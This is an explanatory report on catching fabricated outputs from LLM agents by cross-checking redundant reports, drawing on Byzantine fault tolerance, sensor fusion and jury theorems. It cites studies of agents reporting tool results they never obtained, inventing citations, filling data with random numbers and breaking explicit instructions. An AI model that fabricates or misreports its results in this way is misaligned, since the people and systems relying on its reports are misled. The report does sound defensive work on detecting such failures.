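# Detecting fabricated outputs from AI agents by cross-checking redundant reports: what Byzantine fault tolerance and sensor fusion predict

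## How an AI agent that makes up its output resembles a faulty sensor

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter. Developers often connect several agents, so that one works from what another has written. Sometimes an agent writes down a result it never obtained, such as a figure from a file it failed to open or the output of a program it never ran. Engineers of aircraft, industrial plants and computer networks have long had a similar problem with sensors and processors that send wrong values without warning, and they have two bodies of theory for it. Sensor fusion combines several readings of one quantity into a better estimate. Byzantine fault tolerance keeps a group of computers working correctly when some of them misbehave in arbitrary ways. Both rely on comparing redundant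 sources, and the question is how much of each theory applies when the sources are AI agents.

### A chain has nothing to compare

In a pipeline that answers questions about companies, one agent might search for the annual accounts, another extract the figures, and a third calculate margins and growth rates. The result goes to a consumer, which is the agent, program or person that has to decide what to believe or do. We call each agent's answer a report. Because the agents all do different jobs, there is only one report on any given figure, and the consumer has nothing to compare it with. If the extracting agent supplies a wrong revenue figure, the calculating agent can deliver a wrong margin even if its arithmetic is correct.

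*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested how one early mistake affects a single agent's final answer, rather than how mistakes spread between agents. Gurram let the agent write its first tool call, then changed one value before the call ran, such as replacing London with Manchester or one patient's identifier with another's. Over 1,085 pairs of runs on seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. When the altered call ran without an error message, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The agents could have noticed that they had the weather for the wrong city and called the tool again, but they rarely did. Most of these models are now old, and the set-up withheld the exact format that each tool expected, so the absolute error rates are a poor guide to current systems.

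A chain of agents has a little redundancy by accident, because an agent doing calculations may reject a profit margin of 140%. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) calls this unintentional redundancy and distinguishes it from protective redundancy, which designers add to stop an error from becoming a failure. For AI agents, protective redundancy means putting the same question to several of them and paying for every answer.

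### Fabrication, error, crash and lie

A fabrication is a report presented as the result of observation, retrieval or computation that did not produce it. Suppose an agent reports that a company's revenue was $53.0 million, and the figure is wrong. If the agent opened the accounts and read the wrong row, it made an honest error. If it never opened the accounts but presented the figure as coming from them, it fabricated the figure. If it had the right figure and sent another one to mislead, it lied. If it had crashed, it would have sent no figure, or only an error message. The definition of fabrication doesn't depend on intent, so some lies are fabrications, but an agent can also fabricate a report without meaning to mislead. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) makes a similar distinction for people. It defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them",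 and does not count honest error as misconduct.

Cases of agents making up output are easy to find. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), on AI agents in the Earth sciences, describes agents that filled variables named like climate-model output with random numbers when a download failed. In one literature review, 7 of the 21 publication identifiers an agent cited had not appeared in any of its search results. *PRBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce physics papers, describes an agent that wrote a nearly complete simulation but then drew its figures from a ready-made decay formula with the constants typed in, although the instructions explicitly forbade this.

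Some fabrications have a mechanical cause. Gurram found that agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Among the proprietary models, no tool ran in 469 runs. In 462 of those, the model had written its tool call and final answer together, and the surrounding software accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start. Any result in such an answer was the model's prediction of what the tool would return. This hardly looks like deception, but the consumer still receives a made-up number.

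Engineers also sort failures by whether the receiver gets a warning. Avizienis et al. call a crash with an error message a signaled failure, and a wrong value that looks normal an unsignaled one. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke the tools of four agents in 2,100 runs to see which kind of failure would follow. When the operating system refused access to a file, the agent admitted failure or gave no result in 78.1% of runs and fabricated an answer in 15.3%. When the tool returned only part of the data, with no sign that anything was missing, the agent fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs. One agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, 32,000, as "total revenue across all rows". The correct total was 48,750.

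That example is a borderline case of fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues count any answer that asserts wrong or unsupported values as fabricated, which is broader than the definition above. The agent did add up the rows it had, and only its claim to have covered all of them was unfounded, so one could reasonably call this an honest error. Rates of "fabrication" will differ partly because different experiments classify such cases differently.

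A consumer who sees only the report usually cannot tell whether a figure was misread, invented or planted, because all three can produce the same string of characters. Human annotators had the same trouble in Gurram's study. Three of them judged answers against a description of the task, without the correct tool output, and the majority accepted eight answers from agents that had run no tool. The invented citations in the Earth-science case were discovered because someone could compare them with a log of what the agent had retrieved.

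### Faults of any kind

If the consumer can't tell the causes apart, it makes sense to look for methods that work whatever the cause. The concept of a Byzantine fault is useful here because it puts no limit on how a source can fail. The source may send anything, including well-chosen lies, and may work together with other faulty sources. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around an enemy city must agree by messenger on a plan, while some of them might be traitors who "may do anything they wish". A traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat.

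Equivocation means telling different receivers different things. (Avizienis et al. use "Byzantine" only for this behavior; this report uses the broader sense from here on.) Equivocation is a danger when several consumers have to act in step, or when the agents pass messages among themselves. It is not a problem for a single consumer that gets one report from each agent.

Every method of cross-checking sources has a fault bound, f, the largest number of faulty sources out of n that it can tolerate. The number of sources needed for a given f depends on how they fail. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, showed that tolerating one failure takes two sensors if a failed sensor is always detectable, and four (3f + 1, with f = 1) if it may send anything. Guarding against an agent that admits failure therefore takes fewer redundant agents than guarding against one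 that fabricates.

Masking a fault is also different from detecting it. Masking means getting a good result despite faulty reports, while detection means establishing which reports are faulty. Suppose three thermometers give the ranges 10 to 12 degrees, 11 to 15 and 14 to 16, and at most one of them is wrong. The true temperature must lie in at least two of the ranges, so the consumer can use the answer that it is somewhere between 11 and 15. The lowest and highest ranges don't overlap, so one of those two thermometers must be faulty, but the readings don't show which. Marzullo makes the same point with a similar diagram. This ambiguity is a problem for someone who wants to catch fabricating agents as well as get the right number.

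### The correspondence

The comparison pairs the parts of the two systems like this:

| Sensor system | Agent system |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Agent |
| Physical quantity, such as a temperature | Question, such as last year's revenue |
| Noise | Ordinary error, such as a misread row |
| Stuck or spoofed reading | Fabrication |
| Fusion center, which combines the readings | Consumer |

The row on stuck and spoofed readings is the most important part of the comparison. A stuck thermometer keeps reporting a believable temperature that no longer depends on the actual temperature. Similarly, a fabricated revenue figure may be believable, or even correct by luck, but it would have been the same if the accounts had contained a different number. Spoofing, where an outsider feeds the sensor a chosen value, is closer to a lie. The row on noise fits less well because a thermometer's noise usually scatters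 readings in a narrow band around the true value, whereas an agent that mistakes thousands for millions is off by a factor of a thousand.

The example used from here on is a consumer who asks seven agents for a company's revenue last year, which was $48.2 million. Five agents look it up and report values between $48.1 million and $48.3 million. The other two invent figures of $53.0 million and $45.5 million. The consumer has planned for f = 2, the most that the 3f + 1 rule allows when n = 7.

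This case is easy as it stands, since the five agree with each other and the two agree with nobody. It is easy because it meets four assumptions that the comparison takes from engineering, all of which Marzullo builds into the sensor problem.

1. There is one true value. All the thermometers measure the same temperature at the same moment. Revenue looks equally definite, but a company may publish a figure and restate it a year later, or give one for the parent company and another for the group, and then two agents can disagree and both be right. If the question is whether to buy the shares, there may be no true value to find.

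2. The consumer can compare the reports. Two temperature ranges overlap or they don't. Two paragraphs of analysis are another matter, and even short answers cause trouble: when Gurram checked agents' calendar entries, one case stayed ambiguous because the agent had written "All Hands Meeting" where the task had "All Hands".

3. At most f sources are faulty. An engineer can base f on the known failure rate of a type of sensor. Agents have nothing as dependable, partly because their failures depend so much on what they read. In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, the type of tool failure accounted for 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication as the choice of model did. If all seven agents read the same cut-off file, there is no good reason to expect only two bad reports.

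4. The remaining sources are right within known limits. Marzullo calls a sensor correct only if its range contains the true value and is not too wide. An agent that fabricates nothing can still miss by any amount. In Gurram's runs without any tampering, more than half of the final answers were wrong, and many of those were plain mistakes.

The last two interact because a fusion method counts every report outside the limits as faulty, whether the agent invented it or made an honest error. So if one of the five diligent agents misreads a row and reports 4.82 million, the consumer has three faulty sources instead of two, and the guarantee for f = 2 no longer holds.

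### Who has proposed it, and what could test it

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, set out the comparison at length. They propose to treat unreliable or malicious AI modules as the faulty members of a Byzantine system: 3f + 1 modules receive the same input, and a voter or an agreement protocol settles on one output. Where outputs are hard to compare, they suggest reducing them to a common set of options, such as a label or a high-level command. Surviving a single fault takes four modules, and so four times the computation.

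The paper by deVadoss and Artzt is a design argument without experiments, and they acknowledge two weaknesses. Identical modules may all make the same mistake, so they recommend modules that differ in design and training data. Modules that share a flawed objective could also "consistently agree on a bad decision". DeVadoss and Artzt further concede that a voting threshold can miss a hazard that only one specialized module detects. In one of their examples, four of a car's five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, the fifth classifies it as a person, and the car drives on. The four are right in the example, but the votes would be the same if the object were a person and only the fifth module had recognized it.

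Others have made the comparison too. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) cites BlockAgents, a 2024 scheme that coordinates agents through a blockchain, and a 2025 paper by Jo and Park on coordinating agents without a central leader. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) weights each agent's vote by a measure of its confidence, and reports good results with 85.7% of the agents (six out of seven) faulty. A simple majority vote could not tolerate that many faults, so the results must depend on the confidence measure. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that this scheme relies on faulty agents to report their confidence honestly, and has the receiving agent compute it instead.

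Four kinds of evidence bear on these proposals. A theorem establishes what a consumer can count on if its assumptions hold, but not whether seven real agents satisfy them. The service record of redundant systems shows how well such assumptions have held in practice, though the sources were mostly instruments and conventional software. Measurements of language models bear directly on how large f has to be, but they go out of date quickly and depend on the software around the model. In Gurram's study, one model called its tools in 61% of runs under one interface and 93.5% under another. Experiments that plant faulty agents in a group come closest to testing the whole idea, but the experimenters decide how the faulty agent behaves, and an agent instructed to give wrong answers may be easier to catch than one that fills a gap with its own prediction.

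## What the theorems guarantee when only a few sources are faulty

Proposals for cross-checking AI agents often borrow the rule that withstanding f faulty sources takes n ≥ 3f + 1 sources in total. The rule comes from a problem in which several receivers must all reach the same result while a faulty source sends each of them something different. A single trusted consumer that receives every report directly needs only an honest majority, n ≥ 2f + 1. Seven agents can therefore withstand two faulty ones under the first bound and three under the second. deVadoss and Artzt ask for four modules to withstand one fault, whether a voter or an agreement protocol combines the outputs, but three would be enough with a voter that never fails.

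### Several receivers who must agree

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, considered processors that each hold a private value, such as a clock time or a sensor reading, and exchange messages in pairs. All the working processors must produce the same list of all the processors' values, and the entry for each working processor must be the value it really holds. The entry for a faulty processor can be anything. Pease and colleagues proved that a procedure can guarantee this only if n ≥ 3f + 1, where n is the total number of processors and f is the number that are faulty. Until then, engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

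Three processors are too few to tolerate one fault. Call them A, B and C, and suppose C is faulty and sends the value 1 to A and 2 to B. B then reports to A that C's value is 2. Either C sent A and B different values, or C is honest with the value 1 and B is misreporting it. A can't tell which, and it must record 1 if C is honest, so it has to record 1 in both cases. By the same reasoning, B has to record 2. A and B are both working correctly but their lists differ, so the procedure has failed. Further rounds of messages don't help, because C can keep sending each processor messages consistent with the value it first sent. The argument extends to any group of 3f or fewer, since such a group divides into three blocs of at most f members each, and one bloc can behave as C does.

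Adding a fourth processor, D, resolves this. Each processor sends its value to the others and then passes on the values it received, so it has three versions of every other processor's value, one direct and two relayed. It records the majority version, or a blank if no two match. If C sends 1 to A and 2 to B and D, then A, B and D each have one 1 and two 2s, and record 2.

Withstanding f faults takes f + 1 rounds and, by Lamport and colleagues' count, up to (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages. Settling a single agent's value when n = 7 and f = 2 can therefore take 120 messages. Accepting approximate agreement doesn't reduce the number of participants required. Lamport and colleagues showed that if three generals could coordinate their attacks to within ten minutes of each other despite one traitor, they could also agree on whether to attack or retreat, by letting one o'clock mean attack and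 two o'clock mean retreat. Three generals with one traitor can't reach that agreement, so they can't coordinate approximately either. Consumers who only need revenue figures within $0.1 million of each other therefore still need 3f + 1 participants.

Digital signatures do help. A faulty processor can still lie about its own value, but it can't alter a value it passes on without being detected. In the three-party case, B can now show A the 2 with C's signature on it. A then holds two different values that only C could have signed, and knows that C is faulty. With signatures, Pease and colleagues could guarantee identical lists for any number of faulty processors. Choosing a good value from the list by vote still takes an honest majority, so the requirement is again 2f + 1. But a signature only proves who sent a report and that nobody changed it on the way, so an agent can still sign an invented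 revenue figure.

Designers of agent systems can defend against equivocation more simply by having each agent post its report once, in a log that all the consumers read. A faulty agent then has to give everyone the same report. Control engineers call such an agent malicious, and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) treats it as a weaker special case of a Byzantine one. Lamport and colleagues warned that sharing a wire doesn't guarantee agreement in hardware, because a faulty unit can put a marginal signal on it that some processors read as 0 and others as 1. Text in a shared log can be ambiguous too. If an agent posts "revenue of 48.2 million" without a currency, one consumer may take it for dollars and another for euros.

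The 3f + 1 theorem is also only about whether a suitable procedure exists. It doesn't guarantee that agents will reach agreement by whatever method they use, as Anand and Pappas (2026) point out in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. The honest agents have to follow the procedure exactly, so it makes sense to run it in ordinary code and have the language models supply only the values.

### One consumer that hears every source

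None of this machinery is necessary when there is only one receiver, because it has no other receiver to agree with. *Proximal Byzantine Agreement* (Shadmon and Arden, 2025) mentions industrial control systems, where a single controller is often the only consumer of the redundant outputs. The consumer with seven revenue reports is in the same position if it is reliable. If it is another language model that might fail, a designer may want to run several copies, which would then have to agree with one another, and the 3f + 1 rule would apply again.

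Suppose seven agents report 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 500 and 500, and the last two made up their figures. The mean is about 214, far from every report, while the median, the fourth-smallest value, is 101. Statisticians measure this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to push the result as far as they like. One bad report is enough to do this to the mean, however many good ones there are, but doing it to the median takes half of all the reports.

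The median lies between two honest reports whenever fewer than half the reports are faulty (f < n/2). With seven reports and at most three faulty ones, the four lowest must include an honest report, so some honest value is no higher than the median. The four highest must also include one, so some honest value is no lower. The same argument works for any n, however the faulty agents chose their numbers and even if they chose them together.

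Fabricated reports can still move the median within the honest range. The median of the five honest reports alone was 100, and the two reports of 500 raised it to 101. If the agent that reported 98 had also reported 500, the median would have been 102, the highest honest value. This shift hardly matters when the honest reports are close together. If they ran from 60 to 140, the consumer would be guaranteed only a median somewhere in that range.

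When reports contain several numbers, taking the median of each number separately can produce a result that doesn't add up. Suppose three agents report a company's revenue, costs and profit as (10, 6, 4), (11, 10, 1) and (13, 8, 5). Each report adds up, but the medians are 11, 8 and 4, which don't. The geometric median treats each report as a point in space and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which adds up if every report does. Shadmon and Arden build their method on it because it stays robust while fewer than half of the reports are corrupt. Their method needs 4f + 1 sources to tolerate f faulty ones, partly because it allows for messages that never arrive. An older family of methods needs (d + 2)f + 1 sources for reports with d numbers. With two faulty sources and three numbers per report, the first needs nine sources and the second needs 11.

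### Trimming the extremes

The median discards a lot of information, since averaging several honest reports would usually reduce their ordinary errors. A compromise is to drop the f largest and f smallest values and average the rest. In the example, with f = 2, the consumer drops 98, 99 and the two 500s, then averages 100, 101 and 102 to get 101. Every remaining value is within the honest range. If one were higher than all the honest reports, the f values dropped from the top would also have to be faulty, making f + 1 faulty reports, more than the assumed maximum of f. With seven reports and f = 3, only the median remains.

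Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1985), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, developed methods of this kind for receivers that have to agree with each other, repeating the step over several rounds. For example, three honest agents might have the values 98, 100 and 102, while a faulty fourth sends 0 to the first and 500 to the other two. Each honest agent drops the highest and lowest of its four values and averages the remaining two. The first moves to 99 and the others to 101, so the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 2. If the faulty agent keeps sending these values, the gap shrinks to 1 in the next round, then 0.5. The faulty agent can slow this convergence, but it can't stop it or move any honest agent outside the original range of 98 to 102.

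Later variants of this filter are known as the mean-subsequence-reduced (MSR) family. One, W-MSR, is for networks in which agents hear only from their neighbors. Each agent compares its neighbors' values with its own, drops up to f of those above it and up to f of those below it, and averages what is left. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), one advantage of the method is that no agent has to know the layout of the network or work out which neighbors are misbehaving.

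But trimming can fail even when every agent is honest. For example, eight agents could be split into two teams of four, with each agent hearing all of its own team and exactly one member of the other. One team starts with the value 10, the other starts with 20, and every agent trims with f = 1. Each agent then hears only one value that differs from its own and drops it as an extreme, so no agent changes its value and the teams never agree. The network is well connected by the usual standard, since cutting any agent off requires removing four others. It also meets both conditions that Anand and Pappas quote for an agreement procedure to exist (n ≥ 3f + 1, and f less than half the connectivity). *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) explains, for a similar example, that trimming fails because no agent in either group gets enough information from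 outside its group.

A property called r-robustness rules this out. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbors outside that group. The two-team network is only 1-robust. W-MSR is guaranteed to bring the honest agents to agreement, at a value within the range of their starting values, if the network is (2f + 1)-robust and no honest agent has more than f faulty neighbors. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) gives this theorem and also states that 2f-robustness is not always enough, since for every f above zero, W-MSR fails on some 2f-robust network.

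For AI agents, this matters when developers arrange them in teams whose members communicate mostly with each other. Each team would then trim the other teams' findings as outliers. The problem doesn't arise if all the reports go directly to one consumer.

### Reports with a margin of error

A measuring instrument usually has a stated accuracy, so each reading amounts to a range. Marzullo's method generalizes the reasoning about the three thermometers: if at most f of the n ranges are faulty, the true value lies in at least n − f of them. The fused range runs from the smallest point that lies in n − f or more ranges to the largest such point. Here are five reports, one of them fabricated, for a consumer that allows for f = 1:

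| Source | Range | Width |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 to 12 | 4 |
| B | 9 to 11 | 2 |
| C | 9.5 to 12.5 | 3 |
| D | 7 to 10.5 | 3.5 |
| E (fabricated) | 14 to 16 | 2 |

The consumer needs points that lie in at least four ranges. Going up the scale, one range covers the points from 7, two from 8, three from 9 and four from 9.5. After 10.5 the count drops to three, and it never returns to four. The fused range is therefore 9.5 to 10.5. E's range doesn't overlap it, so E's range can't contain the true value, and the consumer has detected the faulty report as well as masked it. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used a computer proof checker to prove that the fused range always contains the true value if no more than f sources are faulty.

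A correct range can still be too wide to use, so Marzullo also proved limits on the width. If f is below n/2, the fused range is no wider than the (2f + 1)th narrowest report. In the example, the third narrowest report has a width of 3, and the fused range has a width of 1. But the report that sets this limit may be faulty and absurdly wide. If f is below n/3, the fused range is no wider than the range of at least one correct source.

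Suppose two correct sources report 9 to 10 and 10 to 12, and a faulty third reports 0 to 100. With f = 1, the fused range is 9 to 12, which is wider than either correct range. If a fourth source, also correct, reports 9.5 to 11.5, the fused range shrinks to match it.

This is why Marzullo's sensors need 3f + 1 for faults of any kind, although there is only one receiver and no equivocation. The extra sources protect against faulty ranges of unlimited width. A consumer that rejects any range wider than some fixed limit can do with 2f + 1. (It would gain from having more. When n is exactly 2f + 1 and every report overlaps the result, the fused range can't be narrower than the narrowest report.)

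Marzullo expected the detection step to miss some faulty sensors, and a small change to the example shows how. If E's range slides downward, the fused range stays the same and E remains exposed until E's lower end reaches 11, where A, B and C still overlap. The point 11 then lies in four ranges, so the upper end of the fused range jumps from 10.5 to 11 and E is no longer exposed. A fabricator who can guess what the others will report could exploit this. Rushby worried that such jumps could jolt the machinery a controller operates. He preferred an alternative by Schmid and Schossmaier that runs from the (f + 1)th largest lower end to the (f + 1)th smallest upper end. For the five reports, this gives 9.5 to 11 both before and after E slides. This range is a little wider than the original fused range, but it doesn't jump.

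Often the consumer wants a single number. The Brooks-Iyengar algorithm, from 1996, finds every stretch of the scale where at least n − f ranges overlap and averages the midpoints, weighting each by the number of ranges that overlap there. In the original example there is only one such stretch, from 9.5 to 10.5, so the estimate is 10.0. The weights matter when there are several. If E had honestly reported 9 to 10.2, four ranges would overlap from 9 to 9.5, all five from 9.5 to 10.2, and four from 10.2 to 10.5. The weighted average of the three midpoints is 9.82, which is slightly closer to the middle of the stretch where all five overlap than 9.75, the midpoint of the whole span from 9 to 10.5.

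Temprana Alonso, Shirani and Iyengar (2022) looked for the best method in *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks*. When several receivers each make an estimate, there is a tradeoff between how accurate the estimates are and how closely they match each other. The best method for a given balance depends on the sensors' statistics. Engineers often don't know these, and even when they do, the method is laborious to compute.

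Temprana Alonso and colleagues therefore proposed a generalized Brooks-Iyengar method. For every possible choice of n − f honest sources, it finds the midpoint of their overlap, then takes a weighted average of the midpoints. With the right weights, it gives the smallest average squared error when the true value is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. In the five-report example, every choice that includes E has no overlap, so the estimate is again 10.0. In simulations with ten sensors, the original Brooks-Iyengar algorithm and Marzullo's also did well when no more than about a third of the sensors were faulty.

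These optimality results need stronger assumptions than Marzullo's guarantee. Temprana Alonso and colleagues assume that a faulty sensor's readings are unrelated to the true value and to other sensors' readings. That assumption might fit an agent that guesses at random, but it doesn't fit two agents that invent the same plausible figure.

For AI agents, the harder requirement is that every honest range must contain the true value. Shadmon and Arden criticize the Brooks-Iyengar algorithm because a single honest source that breaks this rule may leave the system unable to withstand an attack. An agent that reads "$48.2 million" in the accounts can give a sensible margin for rounding, but if it has read the wrong row, its range will be just as narrow and will miss the true value. The consumer has to count such an agent among the f faulty ones or demand ranges so wide that they no longer reveal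 faulty agents.

### Answers that are not numbers

The methods so far need answers that a consumer can put in order. These can include answers that aren't numbers, such as credit ratings, which also have a median. For unordered options, as in a multiple-choice question, the consumer has to take a vote. Lamport and colleagues note that majority voting depends on all the working processors producing the same output. If five honest agents all answer that revenue rose because of higher prices, two fabricators can't outvote them. But if only three of the five give that correct answer, and the other two and both fabricators say an acquisition, the wrong answer wins by four votes to three. Lamport and colleagues didn't consider this a problem for their generals, because if the loyal ones are almost evenly split, neither plan can be called bad. But an answer to a factual question can be wrong even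 when the honest agents are almost evenly split.

Free text is harder still to compare, because language models rarely phrase an answer the same way twice. Conventional processors that run the same program on the same input produce identical outputs, so the voter can compare them character by character. But if five diligent agents give the right explanation in five different wordings, and two fabricators send identical sentences, the fabricators win a vote on exact wording, because their answer gets two votes and each correct one gets only one. Someone has to decide when two answers count as the same before any of the theorems apply.

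No such rule is entirely satisfactory. A strict rule splits the honest majority, and a loose one can count a fabricated answer as agreeing with the real ones. Similarity also isn't transitive. "Revenue rose slightly" is close to "revenue was roughly flat", which is close to "revenue fell slightly", but the first and last contradict each other, so it isn't clear how many votes each has. The consumer could ask another language model to judge which answers match, but the fault bound wouldn't cover that model's mistakes, because n and f count only the sources and the theorems assume that answers are compared correctly.

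A long answer may also be partly made up. The consumer can split it into separate claims and hold a vote on each, which would suit a paragraph with nine sound claims and one invented one. But if only one agent mentions a lawsuit, the other six haven't denied it and may not have looked for it. The generals' procedure uses a default order when a message is missing, whereas counting silence as a "no" in a vote on claims would reject a claim found only by the agent that searched more thoroughly.

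For these reasons the theorems apply best when the consumer asks for something narrow, such as a figure in a stated unit for a stated period, or a choice from a fixed list. Anything that doesn't fit the requested form goes unchecked.

### Agreement and truth

Receivers can agree on a value that is false. If a faulty radar supplies a meaningless value, a solution to the generals' problem can at most "guarantee that all processors use the same input value", as Lamport and colleagues put it. At the extreme of Temprana Alonso and colleagues' tradeoff, where only agreement counts, the best method is for every receiver to output the same constant and ignore the sensors.

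The single-consumer theorems give guarantees about the truth only because they assume that honest reports are close to it. The median is certain to lie between two honest reports, but this puts it near the true revenue only if honest reports are near the true revenue. If all seven agents faithfully copy a figure that the company has since restated, they will agree and the fused range will be narrow, but the figure will be out of date.

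### What to expect from the seven revenue reports

In the running example, five agents report revenue between $48.1 million and $48.3 million, and two invent $53.0 million and $45.5 million. To calculate each method's result, assume that the five honest reports are 48.1, 48.2, 48.2, 48.2 and 48.3, and that the consumer gives every report a margin of ±0.2. The last column shows the results if one of the agents reporting 48.2 misplaces the decimal point and reports 4.82 instead.

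| Method | Two fabrications | Two fabrications and a misplaced decimal point |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 48.5 | 42.3 |
| Median | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 2 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| Marzullo's range, f = 2 | 48.1 to 48.3; exposes both | No range |
| Marzullo's range, f = 3 | 48.0 to 48.4; exposes both | 48.1 to 48.3; exposes all three |

The mean is fairly close in the middle column, but only because one invented figure is too high and the other too low. The median is right in both columns, and for a single consumer it is guaranteed against up to three faulty reports out of seven. The trimmed mean is right in the last column partly by luck. With f = 2 it has no guarantee against three faulty reports, and if all three had been far too high, trimming would have left one of them in.

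Marzullo's method with f = 2 gives no result in the last column, because no point lies in five ranges. A fused range must exist whenever at most f sources are faulty, so its absence proves that more than two reports are bad. The consumer can ask more agents or try again with f = 3, which would identify the agent with the misplaced decimal point along with the two fabricators.

So the theory predicts that the consumer will get the right revenue, to within the spread of the honest reports, and will catch both fabrications. The median stays within the range of the honest reports whatever any three faulty agents send, even if they collude. Detection isn't guaranteed, because a fabricated range that touches the fused range goes unnoticed. With four faulty agents, even the median can fail. If all four report $53.0 million, the median is $53.0 million, and Marzullo's method with f = 3 gives a range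 around that figure and flags the three honest agents as faulty. None of the proofs requires the faulty agents to err independently. Independence matters when the consumer chooses f, which is hard to do if all seven agents can go wrong for the same reason.

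## What the theory says when sources fail together

The theorems hold even when faulty sources fail in a coordinated way, but shared causes can make more sources fail at once than the chosen f allows. Suppose each of seven agents is faulty on 10% of questions, and the consumer takes the median, which withstands three faults. If the agents fail independently, more than three of them are faulty on only about 0.3% of questions. But if all seven run on the same model and its blind spots cause every fault, all seven are faulty on the same 10% of questions, and neither a median nor a vote can withstand that. Testing the agents one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, since each has a 10% error rate in both cases.

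*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) proves that if a shared fault leads a group of copies to endorse the same wrong answer, and the group is big enough to decide the vote, the consumer gets a wrong result at least as often as the fault occurs. Going from seven copies to seventy reduces the effect of random errors but doesn't lower this minimum.

### Condorcet's theorem and its independence condition

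The usual reason for expecting several agents to do better than one is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong doesn't change the odds that another is. A majority vote then becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of voters grows, and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time with three voters, 94% with five and 97% with seven. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. With seven voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 29% of the time.

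Agents that can't see each other's answers may still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that voters who never communicate can still share evidence, concepts and working conditions, any of which can make their votes correlated. Seven isolated agents may have the same training data, prompt and copy of the accounts.

Dietrich and List (2004) give an illustration in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. If you know that a defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors voted to acquit, you would expect the eleventh to acquit as well, because the evidence they all saw must be misleading. Under Condorcet's condition, the first ten votes would give you no information about the eleventh.

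In Dietrich and List's model, jurors independently interpret a single body of evidence, and each is more likely than not to interpret it correctly. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority rises toward the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, but never exceeds it. For example, suppose all the agents read the same file, which points to the right answer 90% of the time, and each agent interprets it correctly 80% of the time. A single agent is then right 74% of the time, including the 2% when it misreads a misleading file. A majority of seven is right 87% of the time, and a majority of a thousand only 90%.

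Giving every agent its own independent source would avoid this ceiling. Such sources are hard to find for a company's revenue, because the annual report, the regulator's copy and the newspaper story usually come from the same accounts.

If we separate the questions with a sound file from those with a misleading one, the agents' errors are independent within each group. But the theorem also requires each agent to be right more than half the time, and with a misleading file each is right only 20% of the time. A majority vote of seven agents is then right about 3% of the time, which is worse than a single agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension, because accounting for more of the common causes makes independence more believable but also exposes circumstances in which nearly everyone is wrong.

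Letting doubtful agents abstain doesn't solve the problem of agents failing together. In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, Karge (2026) proposes a vote in which agents first answer practice questions with feedback. Each agent uses its record to estimate its own reliability, and votes on the final question only if it is confident enough. Karge proves a version of Condorcet's result for this procedure that allows agents to differ in ability but still assumes they answer independently. Because an agent's confidence comes from its overall record, an agent with a good record will also vote on a question in its blind spot.

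### The effective number of votes

The correlation r between two agents' errors measures how often they are right or wrong together, beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let σ² be the variance of a single vote, which is p(1 − p). The variance of the total of n votes has a contribution of σ² from each vote and rσ² from each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average vote:

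variance = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent votes it would be σ²/n. So n correlated votes have an average as steady as that of a smaller number of independent ones, namely

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Correlation r | Seven agents | 100 agents | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
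| 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources that estimate the same quantity with correlated errors. They showed that such a group provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent sources, and found the upper limits on that number "remarkably low".

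*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) explains what r means for copies of one model. On any one question, each copy independently draws its answer at random from those the model might give. The copies' results are correlated across questions because some questions are harder for the model than others. If the model had an 80% chance of being right on every question, r would be 0 and Condorcet's theorem would apply in full. If it were always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest, r would be 1 and a second copy would add nothing. A test of one copy would show 80% accuracy in both cases.

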